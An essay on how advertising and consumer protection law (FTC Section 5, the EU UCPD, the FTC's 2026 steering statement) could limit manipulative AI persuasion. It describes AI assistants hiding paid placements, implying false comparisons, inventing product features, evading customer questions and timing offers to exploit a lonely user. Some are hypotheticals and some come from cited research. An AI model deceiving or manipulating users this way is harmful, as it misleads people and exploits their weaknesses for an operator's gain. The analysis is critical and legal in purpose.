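# What advertising law offers for limiting manipulative persuasion by AI systems

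## What does advertising law forbid, and how does AI persuasion differ from an advertisement?

Advertising law consists of the rules against misleading and exploitative commercial persuasion, including the general consumer protection laws that regulators use to police it. It developed around newspaper ads, broadcast commercials and door-to-door sales. AI systems now recommend products, give advice and keep people company, and the companies behind them often stand to gain from the outcome of these conversations.

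Suppose a parent asks a shopping chatbot for a pushchair that will fit in a small flat. The chatbot asks about the stairs, the car and the budget, then recommends one model. The pushchair suits the parent reasonably well, and everything the chatbot says about it is true, but the chatbot does not mention that the manufacturer paid for the recommendation. Under US law, the company running the chatbot has probably deceived its customer, even though every statement was true, if omitting the payment was likely to mislead a reasonable person and likely to affect the choice.

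This is a fairly easy case because it has a seller, a payment and a purchase. It becomes harder if nobody paid and the assistant learned from experience that naming one product leads to more sales. It is harder still if the parent's opinion changes but they buy nothing.

### How the FTC came to protect consumers

For most of its history, the law left buyers largely to protect themselves. Dickinson (2025), in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, traces this back to fifteenth-century English cases over undelivered wool and spoiled wine. Sellers had to be honest, and a cheated buyer could sue for fraud or breach of contract. This works badly when the seller knows far more than the buyer or when a lawsuit costs more than the goods, and Dickinson gives both as reasons for adding a public enforcer.

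The United States came to regulate false advertising almost by accident. The FTC Act of 1914 created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but it banned only "unfair methods of competition". For about two decades the FTC used those words against false advertising anyway, reasoning that a lying seller takes trade from honest ones. Then it took on Marmola, a slimming remedy made of dried thyroid and a lot of laxatives. According to the FTC's own history of the case, it found the product ineffective and possibly dangerous, but lost in the Supreme Court in 1931. The justices accepted that the FTC's order would have stood if danger to the public were enough. They also found it odd that Congress should care about "preserving the business of one knave from the unfair competition of another". But the statute protected competition, and the FTC had not proved that any competitor lost business.

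The FTC sued Marmola's sellers again in 1935, this time with detailed proof of rivals and diverted trade, and won in 1942. By then the FTC no longer had to show that one seller had hurt another, because the Wheeler-Lea Act of March 1938 (U.S. Congress, 1938) had added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce" to the conduct that Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids. The current U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* has the slightly wider "in or affecting commerce". The wording does not mention advertisements or any particular medium. Congress had kept the original statute general on purpose, since any list of bad practices would soon go out of date, and this is the main reason a law from the age of radio can apply to a chatbot.

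### Deception, unfairness and substantiation

The FTC's Policy Statement on Deception (1983), drawing on decades of decisions, defines deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. "Material" means likely to affect what a consumer chooses or does. The FTC does not have to show that the company fooled anyone or meant to. It judges the net impression, the overall message a reasonable person takes away, rather than the literal truth of each part. Sellers are not liable for foolish misreadings, so a bakery may sell "Danish pastry" made in America even if a few customers believe it came from Denmark. When a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message.

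A practice can be unfair even if it misleads no one. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. The FTC's 1980 policy statement gives the example of a seller who took a home appliance apart for "inspection" and refused to put it back together until the owner signed a service contract. The owner understood the situation but could not easily get out of it. Substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety; emotional harm does not ordinarily count.

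This test is narrow because Congress objected to how the agency used unfairness in the 1970s, against practices it thought contrary to public policy. The 1980 statement made consumer injury the main consideration, and Congress wrote the three conditions into the statute in 1994. The agency still avoided unfairness almost entirely during the 1990s, and the FTC later said it had become "the theory of last resort" in that period. Anyone hoping to use unfairness against AI systems would face the same caution.

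Substantiation is the duty to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. In its policy statement on the subject, the FTC reasons that an objective claim also implies that the advertiser has grounds for it. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have those tests. If the advertisement implies no particular level of proof, the amount required depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A company that advertises a guess has broken the law even if the guess later proves correct, although the FTC may well decide not to pursue the company.

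The main European counterpart is the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD, which covers what traders do to consumers before, during and after a sale. It bans practices that mislead people through false statements, a deceptive overall presentation or the omission of information they need. Hiding the commercial intent of a practice can be a misleading omission, so the pushchair recommendation could break European law too. The UCPD also bans aggressive practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence to impair a person's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits someone's ability to make an informed decision, even without force or lies. A general clause also bans practices that fall short of professional diligence and distort consumers' economic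 behaviour, and an annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. For most purposes, the standard is the "average consumer", someone reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Almost everything in the directive depends on a "transactional decision", a choice about buying, paying for, keeping or giving up a product.

### Who enforces the rules

The FTC can investigate companies, bring proceedings against them and make rules for whole industries. Section 5 exempts some businesses, including banks and common carriers, and gives consumers no right to sue.

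State law fills much of that gap. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025), a paper on consumer protection law and lending algorithms, explains that all fifty states have their own versions of the FTC Act. The typical statute lets the state attorney general seek injunctions and civil penalties, and lets consumers sue on their own behalf, often with lawyers' fees or extra damages to make small claims worth bringing. These laws vary greatly in strength. Two states make consumers who lose pay the defendant's lawyers, and Mississippi has added so many restrictions that its private right to sue hardly exists in practice.

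Competitors also enforce advertising law. The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, lets a business sue a rival whose false advertising has damaged it. Rivals can also complain to the advertising industry's own bodies, such as the National Advertising Division in the United States and the Advertising Standards Authority in the United Kingdom, which are usually cheaper and quicker than a court. Their rulings do not bind the government, and the FTC has said it will not automatically defer to them.

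In the European Union, national authorities and courts enforce the UCPD, and each country must let competitors or others with a legitimate interest, which can include consumer groups, bring cases or complaints. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would repeal the UCPD and replace it with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, both online and offline (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026). The substance of the old rules would survive, and the Commission could itself pursue some widespread infringements, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, so the UCPD remains the law for now.

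The United Kingdom has already made a similar change. Since April 2025, its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to enforce consumer law against businesses without going to court, according to *The CMA’s new consumer protection enforcement powers* (2025) by the law firm Macfarlanes. The maximum fine is 10% of global turnover, according to *CMA’s New Consumer Law Powers Now in Effect* by Paul, Weiss, another law firm.

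### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

None of these laws forbids persuasion itself. Advertising is meant to persuade people, and a chatbot does not wrong someone merely by changing their mind.

Rational persuasion gives a person reasons they can weigh. For example, a chatbot on an appliance site might tell a customer that the more expensive of two dishwashers uses less water, and show its calculation of how many years the savings would take to cover the difference in price. The company wants the bigger sale, but the customer can check the arithmetic and decline the recommendation.

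Deception works by creating a false belief. For example, the same chatbot tells the customer that the price goes up at midnight, when it has been the same for months. Dickinson describes websites that do this with fake countdown timers, but a chatbot can do it in one sentence.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, bypassing their judgment or exploiting a weakness, rather than by giving them reasons. Deception is the kind of manipulation the law handles best, but an AI system can also manipulate people without lying. For example, a companion chatbot, designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant, might learn from months of conversation that a user is loneliest, and spends most freely, after midnight at weekends. It then waits until one of those times to offer a paid upgrade. It describes the upgrade and its price accurately, but the timing exploits the user's loneliness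 without giving them any reason to buy.

Some lawyers doubt that the law should restrict this last kind of manipulation. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, already bans interfaces that manipulate users. Dickinson objects that such bans cover truthful offers that are merely unusually persuasive, and cast doubt on transactions that people entered into willingly. The objection is good when the only evidence of wrongdoing is that the offer worked. It seems weaker against the midnight upgrade, where the system chooses that time because the user's judgment is poorest then. US law provides at least some basis for acting against such cases. In its 1980 statement, the FTC lists undue influence over "highly susceptible classes of purchasers" among the practices it may treat as unfair. But its example is the sale of fraudulent cures to cancer patients, which mainly involved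 deception. The agency also conceded that undue influence in advertising is hard to define, and promised to act only against something close to coercion that does significant injury.

### What sets an AI conversation apart

The closest precedent for an AI conversation is probably the sales visit rather than the advertisement. Sales visits are also private, personal and long, and regulators have decades of experience with them. FTC cases involve encyclopedia sellers who misdescribed themselves and a dance studio whose teams of salesmen would not let customers leave the room until they had signed.

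AI persuasion is new because it can combine the intimacy of a sales visit with the reach of a television campaign. A company must pay its sales force for every hour it talks, whereas one AI system can hold a very large number of conversations at once for little more than the cost of computing. Dickinson similarly argues that online scams are new because reaching one more victim costs so little, not because they are especially deceptive. At several points, the law rests on the assumption that a message will be either intimate or far-reaching, but not both.

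A television commercial is public, so rivals, journalists and regulators can see it, and much enforcement begins when one of them complains. Normally only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. The user has nothing to compare it with and may never suspect that other people got a different answer. It is therefore less safe to assume that someone with a reason to object will see the message.

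An AI system also adapts its message to one person. Courts applying the American "reasonable consumer" or European "average consumer" test ask how a typical person would understand a message, which assumes that many people receive roughly the same message. The rule for targeted groups helps when a seller targets sick or young people. It fits less well when a general-purpose assistant learns during a conversation that its user has cancer and adjusts what it says.

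An advertisement is also a bounded message, so a regulator can examine the whole page or thirty-second spot and judge what it conveys. A conversation unfolds over many turns, sometimes over months, and an impression can build up from remarks that are each harmless. The FTC has long said that it considers the whole "transaction or course of dealing", which gives it a starting point, but the assumption that there is one bounded message to judge becomes harder to maintain.

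AI persuasion can also look like advice. People discount what they recognise as a sales pitch, and the old expectation that buyers look after their own interests depends on their doing so. An assistant answers a question the user chose to ask, as a knowledgeable friend would, so a user who does not notice that an answer is sponsored has no reason to be on guard. The FTC (2016) has a policy on advertisements disguised as something else, but much of what a chatbot tells its users may not be commercial speech, which is all the policy covers.

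The last difference is that an AI conversation may contain words that nobody at the company wrote or reviewed, which has no real precedent in the sales visit or the commercial. Advertising law generally rests on the assumption that someone chose the claim. The FTC presumes that express claims are material partly because a business is unlikely to pay to promote a point it thinks customers don't care about, but nobody made that judgment about a sentence a model produced mid-conversation. The company can still be liable, since the FTC need not prove intent to deceive, and under the European Parliament and Council's directive a court can order a practice to stop without proof of intention or negligence. The duty of substantiation is harder to apply because it requires evidence before the claim is made, and the company may first learn of the claim when a customer complains about it.

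## Can the net-impression test judge a conversation?

The FTC would judge whether the chatbot deceived the parent buying a pushchair by what the parent came away believing, rather than by the individual sentences. Under its 1983 policy statement, the agency identifies the claims in a message, reads them as a reasonable member of the audience would, and asks whether that reading is misleading and material.

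### How the FTC reads a message

Claims can be express or implied. Judge Flaum (1992), in *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, illustrates the difference with a car that does 10 miles to the gallon. One advertiser says it does 30. Another calls it the "Miser", shows it passing one petrol station after another and says it is cheap to run. Both deceive people about fuel economy, but only the first does so expressly.

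To find implied claims, the FTC looks at the whole message, including which phrases sit next to each other. The Listerine label put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" just before a line about colds and sore throats, and the FTC found that this implied the mouthwash could prevent or cure colds. A seller can also mislead by leaving something out, but only if its words or actions create a false expectation, which the missing fact would have corrected.

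A reading can be reasonable even if most people would not share it. In the FTC's view, a message can be deceptive if it misleads only "a significant minority of reasonable consumers", and a seller whose message has two reasonable meanings is liable if one of them is false. Literal truth is therefore no defence, and neither is lack of intent, as Judge Jones confirms in *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

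The last step is materiality. The FTC takes people's preferences as given, even odd ones. It presumes a claim is material if the claim is express, the seller meant to imply it, or it significantly involves health or safety. Claims about cost or a product's central features usually count too. Otherwise the agency may need evidence, such as a survey or proof that buyers pay more for the feature.

The FTC generally does not pursue puffery, which is praise too vague to count as a claim, because ordinary buyers do not take it seriously. Context can remove this protection. When one company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", the FTC rejected the puffery defence because the phrase lent weight to the company's other gross exaggerations.

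AI systems can cross this line in a few words. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) compares a language model's sales pitches for a watch case before and after the model was trained to win over audiences. The original model did not mention the material. One trained version praised "high-quality materials", and another advertised soft, flexible silicone, which the product description never mentioned. The researchers thought the vague phrase leaned towards misrepresentation, but under US law it is probably puffery, whereas the silicone is an invented fact.

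Puffery probably gets less protection in a conversation. "The best tyre for you" is an obvious boast on a billboard, but it sounds more like a finding from an assistant that has just asked about the user's car, roads and budget. The user can also ask what "high-quality" means, and any useful answer will be a specific claim.

### Sandpaper, cheese and a cheque for $3.50

An advertiser might assume that a good product excuses a little stagecraft.

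Colgate-Palmolive argued much the same before the Supreme Court. In three television commercials, it had tried to show that its Rapid Shave cream could soften even sandpaper. Viewers saw the cream applied and a razor immediately shave the surface clean. The "sandpaper" was plexiglass with sand stuck to it, and real sandpaper needed about 80 minutes of soaking before it could be shaved.

By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Colgate no longer contested the finding about speed. The remaining question was whether the fake demonstration would have been deceptive even if the cream worked as shown. Colgate argued that buyers care only about how the product performs. Chief Justice Warren (1965), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co*, sided with the FTC. In its commercials, Colgate told viewers that the cream could shave sandpaper, that someone had tested this, and that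 they were watching the test. The last claim was false, and it was material because the company had invited people to rely on something other than its word, as a seller does with a fake testimonial. Warren still allowed props, so actors may eat mashed potato in place of ice cream, provided nobody presents the potato as proof of the ice cream's rich texture.

The ruling applies readily to AI systems. If a shopping assistant displays a message that it is searching dozens of shops when it is searching none, it offers false proof, even if its recommendation is excellent.

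In the 1980s, Kraft was losing sales to cheaper imitation cheese slices, and it advertised that each Kraft Single was made from five ounces of milk. One commercial showed milk filling a glass to a five-ounce mark while a mother said, "So her little bones get calcium they need to grow." Kraft did use five ounces of milk per slice, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium. The FTC found that Kraft had implied that a slice contained all the calcium in five ounces of milk. It also found that this commercial, which mentioned imitation slices, implied that Kraft Singles had more calcium than most of them, when the amounts were about the same. The FTC rejected this second charge for another commercial that didn't compare Kraft Singles with imitation slices.

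Kraft replied that only 1.7% of people in its own survey would stop buying the slices if they knew about the lost calcium. Flaum still upheld the finding of materiality, because 71% of respondents in other Kraft surveys rated calcium extremely or very important to their purchase, and Kraft had kept running the advertisements despite repeated warnings. He noted that Kraft could still advertise the calcium if it gave the right figure or a prominent explanation.

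The third case shows that accurate small print may not stop an offer from being deceptive. A group of internet companies posted about 4.4 million offers, most with a cheque for $3.50 attached to something resembling an invoice. Under small print on the back, anyone who cashed the cheque agreed to pay a monthly fee. At least 225,000 people and small businesses cashed it, and fewer than 1% of them ever logged on. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Cyberspace.com LLC*, Judge O'Scannlain (2006) held that the mailing created the impression of a refund, and that any reasonable factfinder would have to conclude it was likely to deceive. The unused accounts were persuasive evidence that it had deceived people.

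### When the FTC needs a survey

Kraft's main objection was that five commissioners could not know from their own reading what shoppers would infer. Flaum held that the FTC may rely on its own analysis if an implied claim is "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement". Implied claims run from the obvious to the barely discernible, and the FTC needs outside evidence for all but the obvious ones. It once dismissed a complaint about unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska because it had no evidence that buyers assumed Alaskans had made them by hand.

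The usual evidence is a copy test, a controlled survey that measures what message people take from an advertisement. Andrews and Maronick (1995) note that the FTC often gives this outside evidence substantial weight, especially when its own reading of the ad is not enough. The survey's design also matters a great deal. Cyberspace.com commissioned a study in which 87.9% of 256 people who read the small print understood it. The court gave this no weight because the question was whether people would notice the small print.

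Judge Manion agreed with the result in *Kraft* but worried that a company could test an advertisement, find no false message and still lose because the commissioners read it differently. Flaum himself thought there was a compelling policy argument for making surveys the rule.

The courts may now push the FTC toward using surveys. In 2024 the agency ordered Intuit to stop advertising its TurboTax software as "free" when most taxpayers did not qualify for the free version. In March 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the order without deciding whether the advertisements were deceptive. The court held that deceptive advertising claims belong in federal court rather than before the agency's own judge. In *Kraft*, an appeals court deferred to the FTC's reading of the advertisements because substantial evidence supported it. The FTC gets no such deference when it starts in federal court. It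 can still win on the face of a message, as it did against Cyberspace.com, but it will probably need a survey to prove a subtle implication in a long conversation.

### Six turns about winter tyres

Suppose a driver asks a general-purpose AI assistant which winter tyres to buy for a small car. The assistant replies that more than forty models come in the right size and differ widely in how quickly they stop on wet roads. In the third turn, the driver mentions a long motorway commute and a $500 budget, and asks for help narrowing the choice. The assistant says that it has weighed braking, noise and price, and that three tyres stand out. The driver asks which is best. In the sixth and last turn, the assistant picks the second, which stops sooner in the wet than the others and costs $460 for a set.

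Every sentence from the assistant is true, but its operator gave it data on only six tyres, all from manufacturers that pay to be included. It compared only those six on braking, noise and price.

The express claims about the number of tyres, the criteria, the braking distances and the price are all accurate. The implied claim is that the assistant compared the forty-odd models impartially and found three worth considering. No single sentence states this claim; it comes from putting "more than forty" before "three stand out", much as the Listerine label put germs before colds. The operator might say that "stand out" is opinion or puffery, but the FTC treats an opinion as deceptive if it misrepresents its basis, and this one was based on six tyres rather than forty.

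Whether the driver's reading is reasonable depends on the setting. On a tyre shop's website, most people would expect the assistant to recommend what the shop sells. In a general-purpose assistant they have less reason to expect a limited range, and the FTC would need only a significant minority to believe that the comparison covered the market. That belief is false, so the impression is misleading. As with the fake sandpaper, it would remain misleading even if the chosen tyre were the best of the forty, because the driver relied on a comparison that never took place.

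Materiality also looks fairly easy to show. The false impression concerns how the assistant chose a product on which the driver's safety depends. If the operator told the assistant to present its choices as covering the whole market, the FTC could also presume materiality from that intention. Without such an instruction, the operator could argue, as Kraft did, that buyers would have bought the tyre anyway. The FTC could respond by surveying people on whether they would look elsewhere if they knew about the other models. On these facts the FTC should win, probably with the help of a copy test.

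Simulations have produced similar conversations. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), an AI support agent that knew a laptop's true specifications dodged a simulated customer's questions about the touchscreen and portability, and used vague promotional language to imply that the laptop met the customer's wishes. The agent scored zero on a count of false statements, but a measure that compared the customer's beliefs with the truth detected the deception. That measure tests nearly the same thing as the net-impression test, although this was one illustrative conversation with no human buyer.

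### What counts as the advertisement, and who is the reasonable consumer?

A driver who asks an AI system about tyres and mentions snow may get a different answer from one who mentions motorways, so the FTC has no single advertisement to examine. It could treat each conversation as its own "transaction or course of dealing", a phrase it already uses. It has applied the net-impression test to door-to-door encyclopedia sales presentations, which also varied between customers. But one driver's conversation about tyres would hardly justify the cost of a case.

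The FTC could instead challenge whatever stays the same across conversations. Section 5 covers practices as well as statements, and the operator's decision to show the assistant six tyres affects every driver who asks. A single order could cover thousands of differently worded chats. The FTC's 2026 theory about assistants with undisclosed aims also concerns more than the wording of individual answers. This approach works less well if there is no common instruction and the model has learned from past sales which impression to leave with which user.

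Tailoring also complicates the choice of reader. The test is based on how a reasonable person would understand the message, so a user's private misunderstanding does not count. But that person must be considered "in the circumstances", and in a land-sales case the FTC judged the sellers' statements in light of their audience's understanding. The sensible reader for the tyre conversation is therefore a reasonable person who has said and heard everything in it. That person has mentioned the motorway commute, which makes the recommendation sound carefully researched, but does not share any unusual gullibility of the actual driver.

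The FTC's 1983 statement offers some support for going further on materiality. It cites a summary of tort law under which a fact can be material because the speaker knows that this particular listener cares about it. An assistant with months of chat history may know far more about a user's quirks than a salesman usually knows about a stranger's, so its operator would find it harder to argue that a detail was unimportant because most people would ignore it.

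### Disclaimers, expertise and warmth

The operator of the tyre assistant might open every chat with a notice that it "may feature partner products", but this would probably not prevent a finding of deception. The FTC has long held that a routine disclaimer does not cure a message that goes on to contradict it. Listerine's advertisers conceded that the mouthwash could not absolutely prevent colds and then promised fewer of them. In another case, car buyers had signed contracts stating that credit insurance was optional, but salesmen had talked some of them into ignoring that statement. The notice in the tyre chat is similarly weak because it is vague and the later turns give the opposite impression.

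A better disclosure would come in the fourth turn, next to the recommendation: "I compared six tyres from companies that pay to be listed." The FTC once accepted that the body of a contest advertisement had corrected its headline, because people had to read the text to enter. A disclosure inside the answer has a similar advantage, because the user is already reading the answer.

Telling the truth afterwards is less useful. Under the 1983 statement, a seller that makes first contact through deception may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, has a similar scoring rule. A timely, specific and consistent hedge can prevent a misrepresentation, but a later correction counts as repair and does not erase the misrepresentation. This seems right for conversations, where people build on each answer and may have stopped considering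 alternatives long before the correction arrives.

Apparent expertise fits the test well. The FTC generally treats expert opinion as a statement of fact, and it can act against opinions that misrepresent the speaker's qualifications. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses a case in which ChatGPT told a writer that it would judge their work by reading it "the same way an editor or agent would". On the paper's philosophical account, this would not be true. In legal terms it is an express claim about how the system works, and it could well be material if the writer is deciding whether to pay for the service or hire a human editor.

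ChatGPT also called the writer's piece "stunning", which is harder to classify. If a human critic says this without meaning it, the FTC can challenge it as a dishonest opinion. It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to hold an opinion honestly, so a regulator would do better to ask what the user thought the praise was based on, and whether the system had that basis.

Warmth is even harder to judge because a friendly tone does not state anything, although the FTC may consider images and sounds as well as words. In some settings, warmth might imply that the assistant is on the user's side. Rory Van Loo, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026), expects people to trust shopping agents more because they see them as helpers. If a copy test showed that a significant minority took a friendly manner as a promise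 of loyalty, and the operator was taking payment to favour certain products, the FTC would have an arguable case, though the implied promise would be close to the barely discernible end of Flaum's range. If the warmth only makes people more willing to say yes, it does not create the false impression that the test requires.

### Does the test transfer?

The best argument that the net-impression test can judge a conversation is that it concerns what a reasonable person came to believe and whether that belief was false and important, not whether the message was an advertisement. The FTC has applied it to labels, invoices, television props and conversations on doorsteps. One of the main difficulties in the doorstep cases was that the agency often had to rely on what customers remembered. A chatbot conversation can leave a complete transcript, so a regulator that obtains it can see the order of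 the claims, the wording of the disclaimer and when the user made a decision.

*Deception by Design*, by the law professor Lauren Willis, makes the best argument against relying on the net-impression test to judge a conversation. It argues that digital businesses can become practically immune from deception law without any change in the law itself. Lawyers usually prove deception by reading a specific advertisement as a reasonable consumer would or by testing it on people. Neither method works well if software produces thousands of versions, each aimed at a narrow group at the moment when its members are most likely to respond. Test subjects will not match the people who saw each version, and a laboratory cannot recreate the moment. There are also too many versions to test even a representative sample. Companies' internal documents used to help by revealing an intention to mislead, but software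 that learned to deceive because it was optimized for profit leaves no such evidence.

Willis wrote mainly about advertisements, websites and apps, and her argument seems stronger for conversations. Researchers could copy-test the tyre exchange by showing one group the original transcript and another group a version that mentions the six-tyre limit, then asking both how many models the assistant had compared. But reading someone else's conversation is different from having one's own, because the participants are not shopping for tyres and did not choose the questions.

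This objection is about proof, and it is weaker when one instruction or restriction affects every user. The FTC could prove the six-tyre limit from the operator's records and then test a few typical conversations. The objection is much stronger when a model has learned to leave different false impressions with different people. The law would still forbid each deception, but the FTC might be unable to show a pattern worth pursuing.

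Willis proposes that courts start from customers' beliefs instead. If a company's customers bought something under a false belief about a material fact, the court would presume that the company caused the belief unless it could show another source. Alternatively, courts could treat profiting from customers' confusion as unfair, whoever caused it. Either rule would let a regulator ask actual tyre buyers what they thought the assistant had done, without having to work out why each of them thought so. However, companies would become responsible for some misunderstandings they did little to create, and would have to find out what their customers believe. That does not seem too much to ask of a company whose assistant talks to those customers all day.

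## Is it deceptive to steer an assistant toward aims its users do not know?

The operator of the tyre assistant could have avoided the misleading juxtaposition by having the assistant name one tyre and describe it truthfully, without mentioning the forty models on the market. The driver would still not have known that the assistant could recommend only tyres whose makers had paid. A case against the operator would then depend less on what the assistant said than on what people already assume about assistants.

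In July 2026 the FTC proposed a general theory about that assumption in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The statement deals with steering, which means designing or instructing an AI system to push its answers toward an aim the user did not ask for. The FTC argues that a company that does this without telling its users probably deceives them. The FTC had political bias in mind, and most of its critics have replied on that subject, but the theory looks considerably better when applied to tyres.

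### An order about state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which calls for a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI in place of differing state rules. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order directed federal agencies to look for ways to pre-empt, or override, some of them. It gave the FTC 90 days to explain when Section 5's ban on deception pre-empts state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

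The order particularly targeted Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado then replaced the act with a weaker one. The FTC published its proposed statement on 1 July after a 2–0 vote and took comments until 31 July. It had missed its March deadline, and some observers had assumed that it and the White House had dropped the matter. There seems to be no public record of the agency finalising, changing or withdrawing the statement since comments closed.

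Even a final version would carry little legal weight. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a briefing by the law firm BCLP, notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency can give, and courts would interpret Section 5 for themselves. The statement matters mainly as a plan for cases that this FTC or a later one might bring.

### How the FTC gets from a slogan to a promise

Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, another law firm's briefing, follows the statement's reasoning closely. It comes to roughly six steps:

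1. AI companies market their systems as tools for solving users' problems. The FTC quotes slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". It concludes that companies have told people, expressly or by implication, that they design these systems to give the best answer that technology and resources allow.
2. People have learned to trust these systems with questions about health, money, education and relationships. The FTC cites a finding that users accept answers without further checking more than 90% of the time.
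3. A reasonable user therefore expects an answer that serves the request they made, which usually means an accurate one.
4. If a company secretly trains or instructs its system to serve a different aim, that expectation is false.
5. The false expectation is likely to affect what users choose or do, so the steering is deceptive, whatever the company's motive.
6. The company can avoid liability by telling users about the other aim clearly enough to change what they expect.

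The third step is less rigid than the statement's title suggests. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan quotes a passage in which the FTC accepts that users may expect a chatbot to balance accuracy against brevity, clarity and relevance, or may ask for something deliberately untrue because it is entertaining. Under this theory, then, an assistant may have several aims, as long as users would expect them.

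The first step explains why the FTC generally exempts hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of their technical limits. The supposed promise is to aim for the best answer the technology allows, and a company can keep that promise even when its model makes mistakes. If the tyre assistant confuses two tyres and gives the wrong braking distance, it has made an error. If the company trained it to exaggerate the braking performance of sponsors' tyres, the driver hears the same false number, but the company has deliberately steered the assistant to a worse answer than it could have given.

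The statement also exempts some refusals, including limits that companies impose for cybersecurity. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026), a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, finds this exemption hard to derive from deception law. Sayyed points out that an undisclosed safety rule also steers users away from what they wanted. This objection holds for an assistant that weakens its answer without saying so, but not for an open refusal, because a user who reads "I can't help with that" does not falsely believe they received the best available answer.

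According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), a company can't bury the sixth step's disclosure in its terms of service, and the more the disclosure conflicts with what people expect, the more prominent and persistent it must be. It must also dispel the idea that the company designed the system to give the best answer possible. Steptoe notes that the FTC gives little guidance on what would be enough in practice, but a notice as vague as the tyre assistant's "may feature partner products" would surely fail.

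### Did anyone make this promise?

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) collected warnings from six AI providers. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%". Anthropic tells users in its terms not to rely on an answer without independently confirming it, and Google warns that Gemini may be inaccurate or offensive. ICLE concludes that a reasonable consumer has little basis for expecting perfect accuracy or complete neutrality.

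That is probably true, but the FTC does not claim that companies promised perfect accuracy. A warning about mistakes does not disclose that the company has deliberately pushed the answers in one direction, just as a greengrocer's sign that the scales are sometimes wrong does not disclose that he rests a thumb on the pan. ICLE also accepts that terms of service cannot always cure a deceptive message.

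A better objection is that such slogans are puffery. Few people would treat "an expert in your pocket" as a factual claim about how a company trained its model. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), a think tank's response, cites a federal appeals court that dismissed YouTube's lofty statements about free expression as opinion or puffery. Sayyed adds that the FTC has derived one promise for the whole industry from several companies' slogans. Under *Kraft*, the FTC would need outside evidence to establish such a faint promise.

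The 90% figure comes from a news article about an Anthropic report, which found that 8.7% of users checked the facts and claims that mattered in their conversations with Claude. Szóka and colleagues suggest that the others may have been busy or lazy. The figure shows that people rely on the answers, but it is not evidence of what they think the company trained the system to do.

Without the slogans, the FTC would have to argue that companies deceive users by staying silent about their systems' aims, and its own precedent counts against that argument. Moriarty, a former adviser at the agency, points to *International Harvester*, a case about a fuel hazard that injured people. The FTC's staff argued that offering a product for sale implies that it is reasonably safe. The commissioners refused to call such a pure omission deceptive, since this would have expanded deception "virtually without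 limits". They treated the company's silence as unfair instead, because of the injuries. The FTC's 2026 statement takes no position on unfairness, so its theory depends on showing that companies did imply something about their systems' aims.

A survey could settle much of this by asking users whose interests they think an assistant serves when it answers a question about tyres, a medicine or an election. The answers might well differ by topic. Sayyed suggests that the FTC use its power to demand information from companies, or hold a formal rulemaking, to find out what companies promise, what consumers expect and whether the steering occurs.

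### No victim, and no official truth

In the Techdirt article *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) calls the statement "a policy proposal in search of a problem" because it identifies no false advertisement and no deceived consumer. This objection has limited legal force, since the FTC does not need a proven victim and people misled by a hidden aim are unlikely to know it. It is stronger as a comment on the agency's priorities. According to Sayyed, the main factual support for the idea that companies secretly train models to distort facts is one news story describing an Anthropic employee's remarks. The FTC would not accept such evidence from an advertiser as a reasonable basis for a claim.

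Other critics worry about who would judge the answers. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) say in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". When campaigners asked the FTC in 2004 to investigate Fox News for calling itself "Fair and Balanced", the chairman, Timothy Muris, declined because the agency could not assess the slogan without assessing the news. Szóka and colleagues argue that judging an assistant's neutrality raises the same difficulty, along with constitutional ones.

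Moriarty's reading of the statement partly answers them. On this reading, the legal analysis covers claims about AI models rather than claims in their output. A company may make its chatbot as left-wing as it likes, provided it does not state or imply that the chatbot is something else. The FTC would compare what the company led users to expect with the instructions it gave its system. If a company advertised that it gave its assistant no political instructions, and its records showed that it had, the FTC could prove deception without deciding which political views were right.

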